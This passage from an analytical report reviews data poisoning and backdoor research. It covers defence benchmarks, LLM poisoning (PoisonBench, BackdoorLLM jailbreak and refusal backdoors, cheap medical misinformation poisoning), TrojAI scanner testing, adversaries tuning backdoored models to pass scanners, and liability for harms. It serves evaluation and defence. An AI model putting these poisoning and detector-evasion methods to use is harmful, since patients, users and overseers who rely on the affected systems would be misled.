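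Results also depended on the network design. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace held attack success to about 7% on one convolutional network, the older type of image classifier, but attack success was about 51% on a vision transformer, a newer type. The type of trigger mattered too. NAD and PDB cut the success rate of attacks with small, local triggers to 1% or less on CIFAR-100, but neither stopped Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

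The table shows how the ranking of the defences changed with the poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. The figures are averages over the attacks and network designs. AIBD is a defence from 2025.

| Defence | Accuracy with no poison | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 68% | 32% | 25% |
| PDB | 72% | 34% | 21% |
| Spectral signatures | 69% | 41% | 95% |
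| Metasift | 13% | 8% | 68% |
| AIBD | 4% | 0% | 23% |

AIBD has the lowest attack success at the lower poisoning rate, but it leaves a network that is wrong 96% of the time even when nobody has poisoned the data. The two attack columns aren't strictly comparable because the last one omits Narcissus. Narcissus is a clean-label attack on one class, and one class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't reach a 20% poisoning rate.

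Even a carefully designed summary score can mislead. Abad and colleagues measured how consistent each defence was across datasets with

MADS = average of |ASR − mean ASR|

where ASR is the attack success rate on one dataset and the mean covers all three datasets in the same set-up. A score of zero means that the defence allowed the same attack success everywhere. Three defences came close to zero. Two of them had reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost nothing, and the third was PDB, which didn't work there at all.

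Results from single runs were also unreliable. When the researchers repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half the defences. If a team runs its own defence and a rival's only once each, any difference between the results may be due to chance.

The experiments probably underestimate some defences, since the researchers didn't tune any of them. The researchers also tested fewer than one in ten of the published defences, and only on images. Most of the 183 papers are also about images, although work on text has grown since 2022. The results show that rankings are unstable, but a bank or hospital can't use them to choose a defence for a language model.

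### Attack results are unstable too

A defence can look good simply because the attack was weak. If an attack works 3% of the time on an unprotected network, a defence that does nothing will appear to stop 97% of attempts. Abad and colleagues found that many papers don't report how often the attack succeeds without the defence, so readers can't tell whether the attack was weak.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) showed how much an attack's success rate depends on the test. The researchers re-created the original experiments for four attacks, which succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time, and then changed one condition at a time. The convex polytope attack fell from 88% to 19% when the victim randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, which is normal practice. The feature collision attack fell from 92% to 7% when the researchers mirrored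 the target photograph. The hidden-trigger attack, which had evaded spectral signatures in its inventors' own test, fell from 69% to as low as 18% on a more widely used network design.

Some "clean-label" attacks also turned out to be visible. In one example, the attack changed a picture of a cat so much that the cat was unrecognisable. A person checking the data would probably have removed the picture.

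The researchers then built a shared benchmark with fixed datasets, randomly chosen targets, a limit on how far the attacker could change each pixel, and usually 100 trials per attack. When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, five of the six attacks succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials. The sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes, the most successful attack was Bullseye Polytope, at 44%, compared with 2.3% on CIFAR-10.

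A shared benchmark doesn't show how strong an attack is in general. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, on CIFAR-10 at the same 1% poisoning rate. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, three times the benchmark figure. They trained each network for 40 passes through the data instead of the benchmark's 200, used one network design instead of three, and attacked only pictures of planes. Any of these differences might explain the gap.

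The main finding of one study is that an average success rate hides large differences between targets. The study tested attacks meant to make a model misclassify 100 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts per combination of picture and class. The attacks succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations, but less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

To predict which pictures are hard to poison, Xu and colleagues train many clean networks and count how often they classify the picture correctly during training:

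EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[fₘ,ₙ(x) = y]

Here M is the number of networks and N is the number of passes through the data. The bracket equals 1 if network m gives picture x its correct label y after pass n, and 0 otherwise. With 100 networks and 40 passes, each picture gets 4,000 checks. Attacks on the 50 plane pictures with the highest scores succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest.

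The score is less useful between these extremes, and it isn't ready for use in a standard. Across 200 randomly chosen pictures, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet it failed, and the pictures that should have been easiest to poison were sometimes the hardest.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by its success on the hardest targets. That makes sense for measuring an attack's power, because an attacker who needs one particular person's scan misread may have no choice of target. A test of a defence should also include the easiest targets, because some attackers can choose. A malware author who needs to get only one of a hundred files past a detector can pick the one it is most likely to miss.

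### Benchmarks for language models

Shared benchmarks exist for language models, but they cover only parts of the problem. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested how susceptible 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters were to poisoned preference data. This data, used late in training, consists of pairs of answers marked to show which one people prefer. In one set of tests, the researchers poisoned 3% of the pairs so that the model would mention a chosen subject whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?"

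Attack success was measured as the increase in how often the model mentioned the subject, compared with a clean model. Averaged over four subjects, the increase ranged from less than 1 percentage point for one model to 82 for another. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In one family, the increase was 31 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

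Which model appeared more vulnerable could depend on the subject the attacker promoted. When the subject was Tesla, mentions rose by 59 points in Qwen-1.5-4b and 6 points in Llama-3-8b. When it was Trump, they rose by 7 points in Qwen and 86 points in Llama. A laboratory that tested only one subject would have underestimated how vulnerable one of the models was.

PoisonBench tests models rather than defences. It also can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share matters more, because each type of attack uses one dataset of fixed size, so the two rise together.

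*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with eight attacks, seven defences and six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. But its main comparison of defences covers only one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and two kinds of backdoor. One makes the model refuse ordinary requests, and the other makes it comply with harmful ones (jailbreaking).

The best defence in the comparison was CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words while the model is writing. It cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 84% to 0.09%. The jailbreaking backdoors still had an average success rate of 42% with CleanGen, and between 83% and 86% with the other five defences.

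The comparison also contains what looks like a copying error. It gives 96% as the average success rate of the jailbreaking backdoors without a defence, but all five figures behind that average are identical to the paper's figures for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. The paper's earlier results put the undefended jailbreaking rate at 84%. If that is the right baseline, five of the six defences did almost nothing. CleanGen, which cut the rate to 42%, did better than that figure suggests, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger. A common test would have to define the baseline so that readers don't need to work it out themselves.

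Li and colleagues left defences against other kinds of attack, such as direct changes to a model's weights, for future work. Their comparison used existing attacks, none of them designed to get past CleanGen or the other defences. Neither benchmark covers poisoned web text or models that act as agents, which seem most relevant to the systems of late 2026. Both benchmarks' data and code are public, which helps other researchers check the results but also lets a developer adjust a defence until it does well on the benchmark.

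### What TrojAI got right, and where it fell short

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, came closest to a common test for scanners. According to Reese and colleagues, its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, over more than two dozen rounds. The evaluators normally divided each round's models into a public training set, a secret test set and a secret holdout set.

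Each research team put its detector and the software it needed into a sealed file called a container and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the container on the test models without a network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. The teams never saw the test models, so they couldn't study them by hand or adjust the detector while it ran. A team could submit about once every 12 hours. The evaluators could use the holdout models to check whether anyone had learned about the test set through repeated submissions.

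The secret test sets exposed failures that would not have shown up on a purely public benchmark. In one image round, three early submissions from a team did very well on the public models but poorly on both secret sets. The evaluators found no sign in the submissions they examined that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set.

Teams still built detectors that worked only in one round, even though the test models were secret, because those models had much in common with the public ones. The evaluators later released fewer training models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored example, to push teams towards more general methods. A standard could go further and always test on some models from outside the round.

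The choice of score also affected what the teams worked on. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which for a clean model is

loss = −ln(1 − p)

where p is the detector's stated probability that the model has a backdoor. A detector that wrongly says 90% gets a loss of 2.3, and one that says 99.9% gets 6.9, though both have made the same mistake. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones. The evaluators eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

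Some rounds were also very small. The language-model round in which four teams scored perfectly had only 12 test models, too few to show that a detector rarely flags clean ones. A laboratory would need to test about 299 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%. Training that many large language models would be extremely expensive, though fine-tuning copies of one model would cost less.

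In TrojAI's early image rounds, the evaluators set a score that a team had to reach to beat the round. That score was a research target and didn't certify that a detector was safe to rely on. For repaired models, Reese and colleagues leave the user to decide how much remaining risk and lost accuracy is acceptable. TrojAI excluded tools that search training data, and it has now ended, so a permanent test would need a new host.

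### What a test-method standard would have to fix

The table lists the main choices that a standard would have to make, with evidence of what happens when each team makes its own.

| What to fix | Why |
|---|---|
| Datasets and network designs, including large ones | Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K but ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
| How the victim trains | Random cropping and mirroring cut one attack's success from 88% to 19% |
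| Both the number and the share of poisoned examples | At a fixed 1% share, attack success changed with the size of the dataset, with no consistent trend |
| A minimum attack strength without the defence | A weak attack makes any defence look good |
| How to choose targets and triggers | Changing the promoted subject reversed the ranking of two language models |
| An attacker who has the tool and can design poison to pass it | About 42% of the reviewed papers didn't consider one |
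| How much tuning each defence gets | Default settings probably underrated some defences |
| The number of clean models or datasets | Twelve test models can't show that false alarms are rare |
| The number of repeat runs, and how to report the spread | Attack success varied widely over ten identical runs |
| Hardware and a time limit | Several defences didn't finish within ten hours |
| Who keeps the secret test set and replaces old attacks | Public test sets reward detectors fitted to them |

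A common test would need separate versions for tools that search data, tools that scan models and tools that repair models. Repair tools would need their own version because the test has to measure how repair affects a clean model.

### Whether to write one now

A common test is worth starting on soon because nobody can choose well between defences from the current results. Reese and colleagues describe "a growing need for standardized testing and evaluation methodologies for AI security", and suggest that a certification body or a dedicated team should test models before they go into critical systems. Abad and colleagues also call for standard protocols, partly to save computing time. Their study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. With a public list of verified results, a team with a new defence could run only its own method and compare it with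 the results on the list.

The case against a standard comes mostly from people explaining why poisoning is hard to test, rather than from people who oppose a standard. The drafters of prEN 18282 warn that some security techniques are less mature than others, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that promising defences often fail soon after publication. Reese and colleagues themselves describe a "cat-and-mouse" contest in which attackers easily break defences that rely on rules of thumb. A standard that took as long to write as ISO/IEC 27090 could be out of date by the time it appeared.

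Supporters of a common test can argue that it doesn't require mature defences. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark when the field was much younger, and it quickly showed that several well-known attacks were weaker than they had seemed. The attacks in a test become outdated, but this is manageable if the standard fixes the procedure and a laboratory updates the list of attacks every few months. The laboratory would need steady funding and the authority to retest products that have already passed.

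Attackers can train against a published test. TrojAI tried to prevent this by publishing the procedure and hiding the models. But an attacker can still buy a certified scanner, run it on his own backdoored model and adjust the model until it passes. This is possible with any scanner on the market, but a standard could make the problem worse by persuading thousands of organisations to rely on the same few products. The test should therefore include skilled attackers who have a copy of the scanner and a fixed amount of time. If they fail, that shows only that the scanner is hard to beat within that time.

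An official certificate could also give false assurance. Abad and colleagues say that defences which look effective on easy tests already create a "false sense of security", and a certificate could spread it more widely. A hospital that saw a certificate for TrojAI's perfect scores on strong backdoors would have no reason to expect that one of those detectors did little better than guessing on weaker backdoors. Supporters of certification can answer that sellers already advertise scores from tests they chose themselves, which are even harder to interpret. But a buyer may discount a seller's own claims and trust an official certificate, particularly if it also brings a presumption of compliance with the law.

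These objections apply much more strongly to a pass mark than to a common test procedure. Most of the benefit of comparable results comes from testing every tool in the same way and publishing the full results, including the attacks each tool missed. A standard could require this now without setting a pass mark. Scanners for image classifiers and small language models are the obvious place to begin, because TrojAI has already worked out the procedure and released many of its models. Tests for poisoned web text and for agents need more research first.

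The test could include a pass mark once independent laboratories get matching results for the same tool and tools that do well also work against attacks published after they were tested. Until then, buyers would have to set their own thresholds, as Reese and colleagues recommend for repairs. A large bank may have staff who can do this, but a small clinic probably doesn't.

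## What poisoning does to high-stakes decisions

A small clinic that can't set its own threshold for poisoning will probably judge a model by its ordinary accuracy, and a backdoored model can pass that test. The poison does harm only if someone uses the model on the cases the attacker chose and people act on its answers.

### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital reads 200,000 scans a year with a poisoned model. One scan in 10,000 carries the trigger, perhaps a mark that one type of scanner leaves in the corner of the picture, and the attack succeeds 90% of the time. (The numbers are made up.) The poison then causes

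200,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.9 = 18

wrong results a year. They lower the model's accuracy by 18/200,000, or 0.009 percentage points. If the model is otherwise right about 95% of scans, it also makes about 10,000 ordinary errors a year, so nobody is likely to notice 18 more.

Testing the model before buying it wouldn't have helped much. A test set of 5,000 scans contains half a triggered scan on average and has a 61% chance of containing none. Measured accuracy typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points between test sets of this size by chance, which is more than 30 times the effect of the backdoor. The hospital would need about 30,000 scans for a 95% chance of including one triggered scan, which would probably show up as one more error among roughly 1,500. If the attacker adds the trigger by hand to the scans of chosen patients, a test set collected beforehand won't contain it.

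The harm also depends on what the staff do with the results. If all 18 errors are missed tumours and nobody looks at those scans again, 18 patients go without treatment until something else reveals the disease. That number falls to six if a radiologist reads every scan independently and catches two-thirds of the errors.

### Medical language models

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment in medicine in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They used the Pile, a public training set for language models, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the documents in the Pile mentioned these topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the result. The models gave more harmful answers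 about that field and about medical subjects the attack hadn't targeted.

The researchers then reduced the poison to one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%), which they replaced with vaccine misinformation, according to a passage quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The passage doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. TechSpot puts the share of bad answers at this dose at just over 7%, so the clean model's share was either a little over 2% or almost 7%. In the second case, the poison made little difference.

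The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. Neither changing the prompts nor training the models further on instructions repaired them.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the largest version of LLaMA 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker has to keep the same share of poison as the training set grows. That is reasonable here, because the attack has no trigger and the false articles compete with all the genuine ones about vaccines. A backdoor might need far fewer, as the 250-document result suggests. (NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as models they attacked. This seems to be a mistake, since they trained their own models on altered copies of the Pile.)

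Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks the models' answers. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

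The second figure would be lower in a setting with less harmful content. If half the test material was harmful, the check must have wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless material. At that rate, if only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, about three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. Still, unlike the backdoor scanners, the check needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, because it compares answers with an outside source. It does not help with a model that reads medical scans and reports only "no tumour".

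Hospitals that fine-tune a model also have to worry about the fine-tuning data. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Maryland fine-tuned language models on real patient notes paired with harmful advice (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*). The table shows their results for GPT-4o. The last three columns give scores on medical question-answering benchmarks, with the clean model first.

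| Advice the attack targeted | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 81.9 / 78.9 | 73.6 / 69.9 | 64.3 / 62.3 |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 80.8 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 71.7 | 67.7 / 61.2 |
| Recommends a CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 80.2 / 81.5 | 72.4 / 72.7 | 61.6 / 64.3 |

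The model that recommended dangerous drug combinations scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, 6.5 points lower than the clean version, a gap about three times the standard error of the difference. The researchers describe the benchmark scores as being on the same level, which is true of the model that ordered too many scans but not of this one. A developer who could compare it with the clean version might have noticed the drop, but a hospital that saw only the 61.2% would have had no reason to suspect anything.

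These attacks trained the models only on poisoned answers, and the effect was weaker when a smaller share of the answers was poisoned. The attacks also had no trigger, so anyone who had asked the poisoned model about vaccines for a few dozen patients would have seen the problem, but the benchmarks didn't test for it.

### Medical images

Much of the evidence on medical images comes from very small ones. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, used chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, with a bright square as the trigger. When 1% of the 4,708 training images (about 47) were poisoned, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time and left accuracy at 87%. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of images within each class, caught 99.6% of the poisoned images.

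The same program caught nothing on CIFAR-10 when Tamang poisoned 10% of the images, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. To avoid flagging clean classes, the program treats a group as suspicious only if it makes up no more than 35% of its class. Tamang put all 5,000 poisoned images into a class with 5,000 genuine ones, so they made up half of it. A hospital that had tested the program only on the X-rays would have had no warning that adding more poison could hide an attack.

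Hospitals sometimes use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their data. *Secure yet fragile* describes tests in which backdoors planted by compromised participants succeeded up to 100% of the time with the standard method. One alternative method reduced their success rate to 0% on a set of organ images but remained highly vulnerable on tissue images.

The accounts of how an attack might unfold in a working hospital are all hypothetical. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight scenarios. In one, an insider with access to the image archive adds about 250 poisoned images to a million others, and the model begins to miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. Staff attribute the errors to known inequalities in care. In another, 200 to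 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms, which enter the records used to train a later model.

Abtahi and colleagues call these "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They estimate that the first attack would go undetected for 6 to 12 months, but this is their own judgement. They also write that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough regardless of dataset size, which goes beyond the evidence. The backdoor in *SilentCall* never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and the success of Phantom Transfer depended on the share of the data that was poisoned.

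### Malware detectors

Security provides some of the strongest experimental evidence. Developers often train malware detectors on files that antivirus programs have labelled, which seems to limit outsiders to clean-label poisoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, found that attackers can get false labels anyway. (This is a different team from the one that studied medical advice.)

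Antivirus programs often look for specific short patterns in a file, while a machine-learning detector relies more on the file as a whole. Changing a few bytes can therefore flip the antivirus label with little effect on the features the detector uses. If the detector's training data contains many such near-copies of a malicious program, all labelled harmless, the detector learns to let the original through. Similarly, training it on near-copies of a harmless program labelled malicious makes it block that program.

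The researchers tried this on 30 malicious and 30 harmless target programs, using 13 antivirus programs and eight detectors. They added up to 100 altered copies of each target to the training data. At 100 copies per target, the copies of one target made up 0.06% of the data, and the copies of all 60 made up 3.7%. The detectors then misclassified 92% of the original targets on average, compared with 56% at five copies per target. The detectors' average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points.

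Six defences reduced the attack's success rate only to between 82% and 87%. Five of them were filters that deleted the most suspicious 5% of files in each class. That would have removed all the poison if the filters had ranked the files correctly, but the altered files didn't look unusual. The sixth was Levine and Feizi's voting method, with only five models. Even a unanimous vote among five models can withstand no more than two poisoned examples, so the test shows little about how votes among more models would do.

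The researchers put the altered files into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to submit them to a service such as VirusTotal, which combines the results of more than 70 antivirus programs, and hope that developers collected them. When the researchers submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, the average number of detections rose from zero to 25.9, well above the ten or so that dataset builders often treat as enough to label a file malicious. For 30 altered malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which still clearly indicated malware.

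The experiment is therefore better evidence that someone could get a competitor's software blocked than that someone could get malware past a detector. Developers might prevent both by limiting how many near-identical files they train on, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but the researchers haven't tested this against their attack.

### Finance, driving and the military

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance fraud detector's accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. The share of fraud it caught fell from 88% to 47%, which means it would miss 530 of every 1,000 fraudulent claims instead of 120. An insurer would notice this drop if it tested the model on a reliable set of claims. But it might not notice if it judged the model only by its later records, because undetected fraud is recorded there as legitimate claims.

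*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes how attackers might poison the models banks use for credit scoring and detecting money laundering. They could reverse the labels on past borrowers so that a bank's model approves risky loans, or add fraudulent transactions that look harmless to a money-laundering detector's training data. These attacks are plausible against models that banks regularly retrain, but they are hypothetical.

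Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on lane detection in driving systems, in both digital and physical settings, in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. The attack uses realistic objects on the road as triggers that make lane lines disappear, shift or rotate in the model's output. They report that it improved on the success rate of earlier methods by an average of 10.87% across four lane-detection models. The attacker in this study has access to the original training data and knows which model the victim will use, which is a lot to assume about an outsider.

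*FIGhost* (2025) describes a backdoor in traffic-sign readers that responds to fluorescent ink. The attacker can control when it takes effect, and the defences the researchers tried didn't stop it. The study measured mistakes in reading signs. How often such a mistake would cause a crash depends on factors such as the car's other sensors and the driver.

The literature on military uses of data poisoning consists almost entirely of arguments and scenarios. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that poisoning could distort intelligence assessments and target selection, or lie dormant until a crisis. Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) points out that states have most reason to poison data before a conflict begins, and that the damage could spread to civilian systems trained on the same data. Articles of War's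 *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military AI. None of these sources shows that a state has carried out such an attack, though a state that had would probably keep it secret.

### How often this has happened

Nobody knows how common data poisoning is. Hershkovitz calls it "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and lists four prominent real-world cases, but two of them are research studies. In one, Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia and LAION without making false edits or serving poisoned images to real users. The other, from 2018, examined how altered data could mislead a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The remaining two cases are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the Pravda propaganda network.

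Pravda is hard to classify because its pages can reach a model in two ways. A developer may train on them, or an assistant may find them in a web search while answering a question. Only the first corrupts training data, although both would count as poisoning under prEN 18282.

Companies also try to influence what assistants retrieve. In China, a policy researcher warns that some firms write web pages so that AI assistants will recommend their drugs, though he names no firm (quoted in 张 and 王, 2026, *数据攻防战里的矛与盾*, China Youth Daily). The table lists this warning with the known attempts.

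| Case | Route into the system | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Messages the chatbot learned from | Hostile posts; Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day |
| Spammers' campaigns against Gmail | Training data for the spam filter | No published measurement known |
| Pravda network | Training data, retrieved pages or both | Many pages in Common Crawl; effect of training on them unknown |
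| Poison Fountain (2026) | Training data | None measured |
| Drug marketing aimed at AI assistants in China | Retrieved pages | A general warning, with no named case |

No publicly confirmed case is known in which a hidden backdoor from poisoned training data harmed a patient, a borrower or a driver. How reassuring this is depends on how many attacks would come to light. If attacks occur independently and none has been reported, the expected number of reports is probably no more than about three (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If d is the chance that someone discovers and reports a given attack, the number of attacks could be as high as

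3 / d

The figure would be six if half of all attacks came to light, and 150 if only 2% did. The hospital with 18 extra errors among 10,000 suggests that this share, d, could be very low for a careful attacker, but the true number of attacks could also be zero.

### Do ordinary errors do more harm?

Arguably, hospitals should worry about ordinary bad data before deliberate poisoning. False medical claims are all over the web, and Alber and colleagues describe "incidental" poisoning by people who never meant to influence a model. According to TechSpot, even PubMed, a database of medical research, contains outdated treatments. People also mislabel scans. A teacher in the China Youth Daily article gives the example of a CT scan with a tumour labelled as inflammation.

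The hospital example supports the sceptic. Raising the model's accuracy from 95% to 95.1% would prevent 200 errors a year, about 11 times as many as removing the backdoor. If the two cost the same and all errors are equally harmful, the hospital should improve the model's accuracy.

An attacker chooses which errors the model makes. Ordinary errors tend to fall on difficult scans, where a doctor may already be in doubt, but a backdoor can produce a confident wrong answer on an easy one. The 18 errors a year at one hospital could all be missed tumours, or all affect one group of patients. If 100 hospitals of the same size use the same model, the backdoor causes 1,800 errors a year, and comparing results between hospitals won't reveal them because the model makes the same mistake at each one.

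Most hospitals probably have better uses for their next pound than defending against poisoning, since there is no confirmed case of harm from it. The case for defending against it is stronger in security and military use, where opponents actively look for weaknesses and can exploit one repeatedly. A malware detector that reliably passes a particular program can let an intruder into every company that uses the detector, whereas 100 random errors may do little damage.

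The two problems also share some remedies. Provenance records help a developer remove a careless supplier's data as well as a malicious one's, and developers can use a knowledge graph to find false statements about a drug, whatever their origin.

### Whether human review catches targeted errors

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch an AI model's mistakes. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls human review of important actions the "final and most critical layer" of its proposed defences, but doesn't test it. No known study has measured how often reviewers catch the targeted errors of a poisoned model.

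Doctors can probably catch some of a poisoned model's errors more easily than others. A doctor who sees a recommendation against a routine vaccine has a good chance of noticing the mistake, because the correct advice is well known. A missed tumour is harder to catch. If radiologists look only at the scans that the model marks as suspicious, they never see the ones it wrongly cleared.

The hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of all scans. If they checked 2%, or 4,000 a year, there would be a 70% chance that the sample contained none of the 18 errors. For a 95% chance of including at least one, they would have to check about 15%, or 30,000 scans. Even then, they would probably treat a single error as an ordinary mistake. To suspect a backdoor, they would need to see several errors and notice the mark in the corner.

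Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of older versions and other companies' models, and having doctors review the cases on which they disagree. This is a better use of doctors' time than random checks if the other models don't contain the same poison, but they may if all of them learned from the same public data. Doctors would still have a lot to review. Two models that are each 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question, and whose errors are independent, disagree 9.5% of the time. At that rate, the hospital would have 19,000 scans a year to review, and the backdoor would account for at most 18 of them. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is untested.

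Xu and colleagues suggest also narrowing the search by identifying the cases that are easiest to poison and giving them extra protection. For the hospital, this could mean a second reading by a radiologist. But their score for finding such cases isn't yet reliable enough to decide which patients get that second reading.

Organisations could test their reviewers without poisoning a model. A hospital could take past scans with known diagnoses, replace some of the model's answers with the kind of error an attacker would want, and count how many its radiologists correct. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share the radiologists catch to within ten percentage points. Hershkovitz recommends similar exercises for intelligence analysts, to see how they respond when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable.

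## Who answers for a poisoned decision when there is no agreed test

If a hospital's reviewers miss a targeted error and a patient is harmed, someone has to work out who should pay and whether anyone was careless. In many fields this is easier because there is an accepted test, so developers know when they have done enough, auditors know what to check, buyers know what to demand, and courts know what level of care to expect.

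Encrypted storage has an agreed test. *AI Data Security*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published jointly with the US and other agencies, advises organisations to keep AI data on certified devices that comply with FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption equipment. A hospital can require compliance in a contract, and an auditor can ask for the certificate. However, the agencies write that it is "impractical to prescribe precise methods" for removing poison from web data and call the work "a best-effort endeavor", so nobody can certify it in the same way.

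### A poisoned dataset on its way to a hospital

Suppose a research group publishes a free collection of a million medical scans from many contributors. An outsider secretly adds 300 scans that show tumours but carry a small mark and the label "no tumour". A developer trains a scan-reading model on the collection. A software vendor buys the model, trains it further on its own clean scans and sells the result to the hospital in the earlier example. There, 20 scans a year carry the mark, and the backdoor makes the model misread 18 of them. One of the 18 belongs to a patient whose tumour goes untreated.

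The developer could have searched the collection with one detection tool or ten, but without a common test it could not know when it had searched enough. A competitor that did no searching could sell its model for less.

An auditor could confirm that the vendor had a written procedure for checking models and had followed it, but not whether the procedure was good at finding backdoors.

The hospital could have asked for a guarantee that the model had not been poisoned, but an honest vendor would have refused to give one. The agencies suggest that buyers consider demanding a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from *known* compromised data. The developer and the vendor could both have signed such a certificate truthfully, because neither knew about the 300 scans.

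In court, the patient's expert could cite a study in which a detector caught this kind of poison, and the vendor's expert could cite one in which the same detector missed it. Abad and colleagues found that defences rank differently depending on the dataset and the network, so both experts might be right.

### What an EU provider has to argue

A vendor that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, which helps with regulators because anyone who disagrees has to show why. No harmonised standard yet covers the AI Act's duty on poisoning. The vendor can work from the draft, prEN 18282, but gets no presumption for doing so. CEN-CENELEC warn on the cover that nobody should refer to the draft as a European Standard.

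If there is still no standard when the duty begins to apply, the vendor will have to make its own case, explaining which attacks were plausible given its data sources, why it chose its defences, what its tests found and why the remaining risk was acceptable. The draft's contents list is a useful outline for this file, with separate headings for documenting vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and testing. This vendor would find it hardest to justify using a model whose training data it had never examined, and assessors might disagree about whether to accept its reasons.

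Even a harmonised standard wouldn't settle the patient's claim for compensation, because the presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it explicitly includes software and AI, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) states that member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and that it covers products that reach the market after that date. The patient would not need to prove that the vendor was careless, so the lack of an agreed test matters less than in a negligence case. But she would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her.

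The Directive also widens the range of companies that can be liable, according to Reed Smith, so she might be able to sue the developer as well as the vendor. The research group is a less likely defendant, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it isn't clear that a dataset counts as a product. The vendor couldn't reduce what it owed her by blaming the attacker, because the Directive doesn't let a third party's actions reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect.

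According to Reed Smith, breaking cybersecurity requirements or failing to supply security updates can make a product defective, and a company can't exclude this liability by contract. These rules would help the patient most if someone had already found the poison. If a researcher had reported the 300 scans a year earlier and the vendor had left the model unchanged, she could point to the missing update. Without such a report, she might have to rely on the vendor's general security duties. The AI Act's duty on poisoning doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, about 20 months after the new liability rules take effect.

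Proving the cause would be difficult. The model makes about 10,000 ordinary errors a year at this hospital and 18 because of the backdoor. If the patient knows only that it misread her scan, the chance that the backdoor was responsible is

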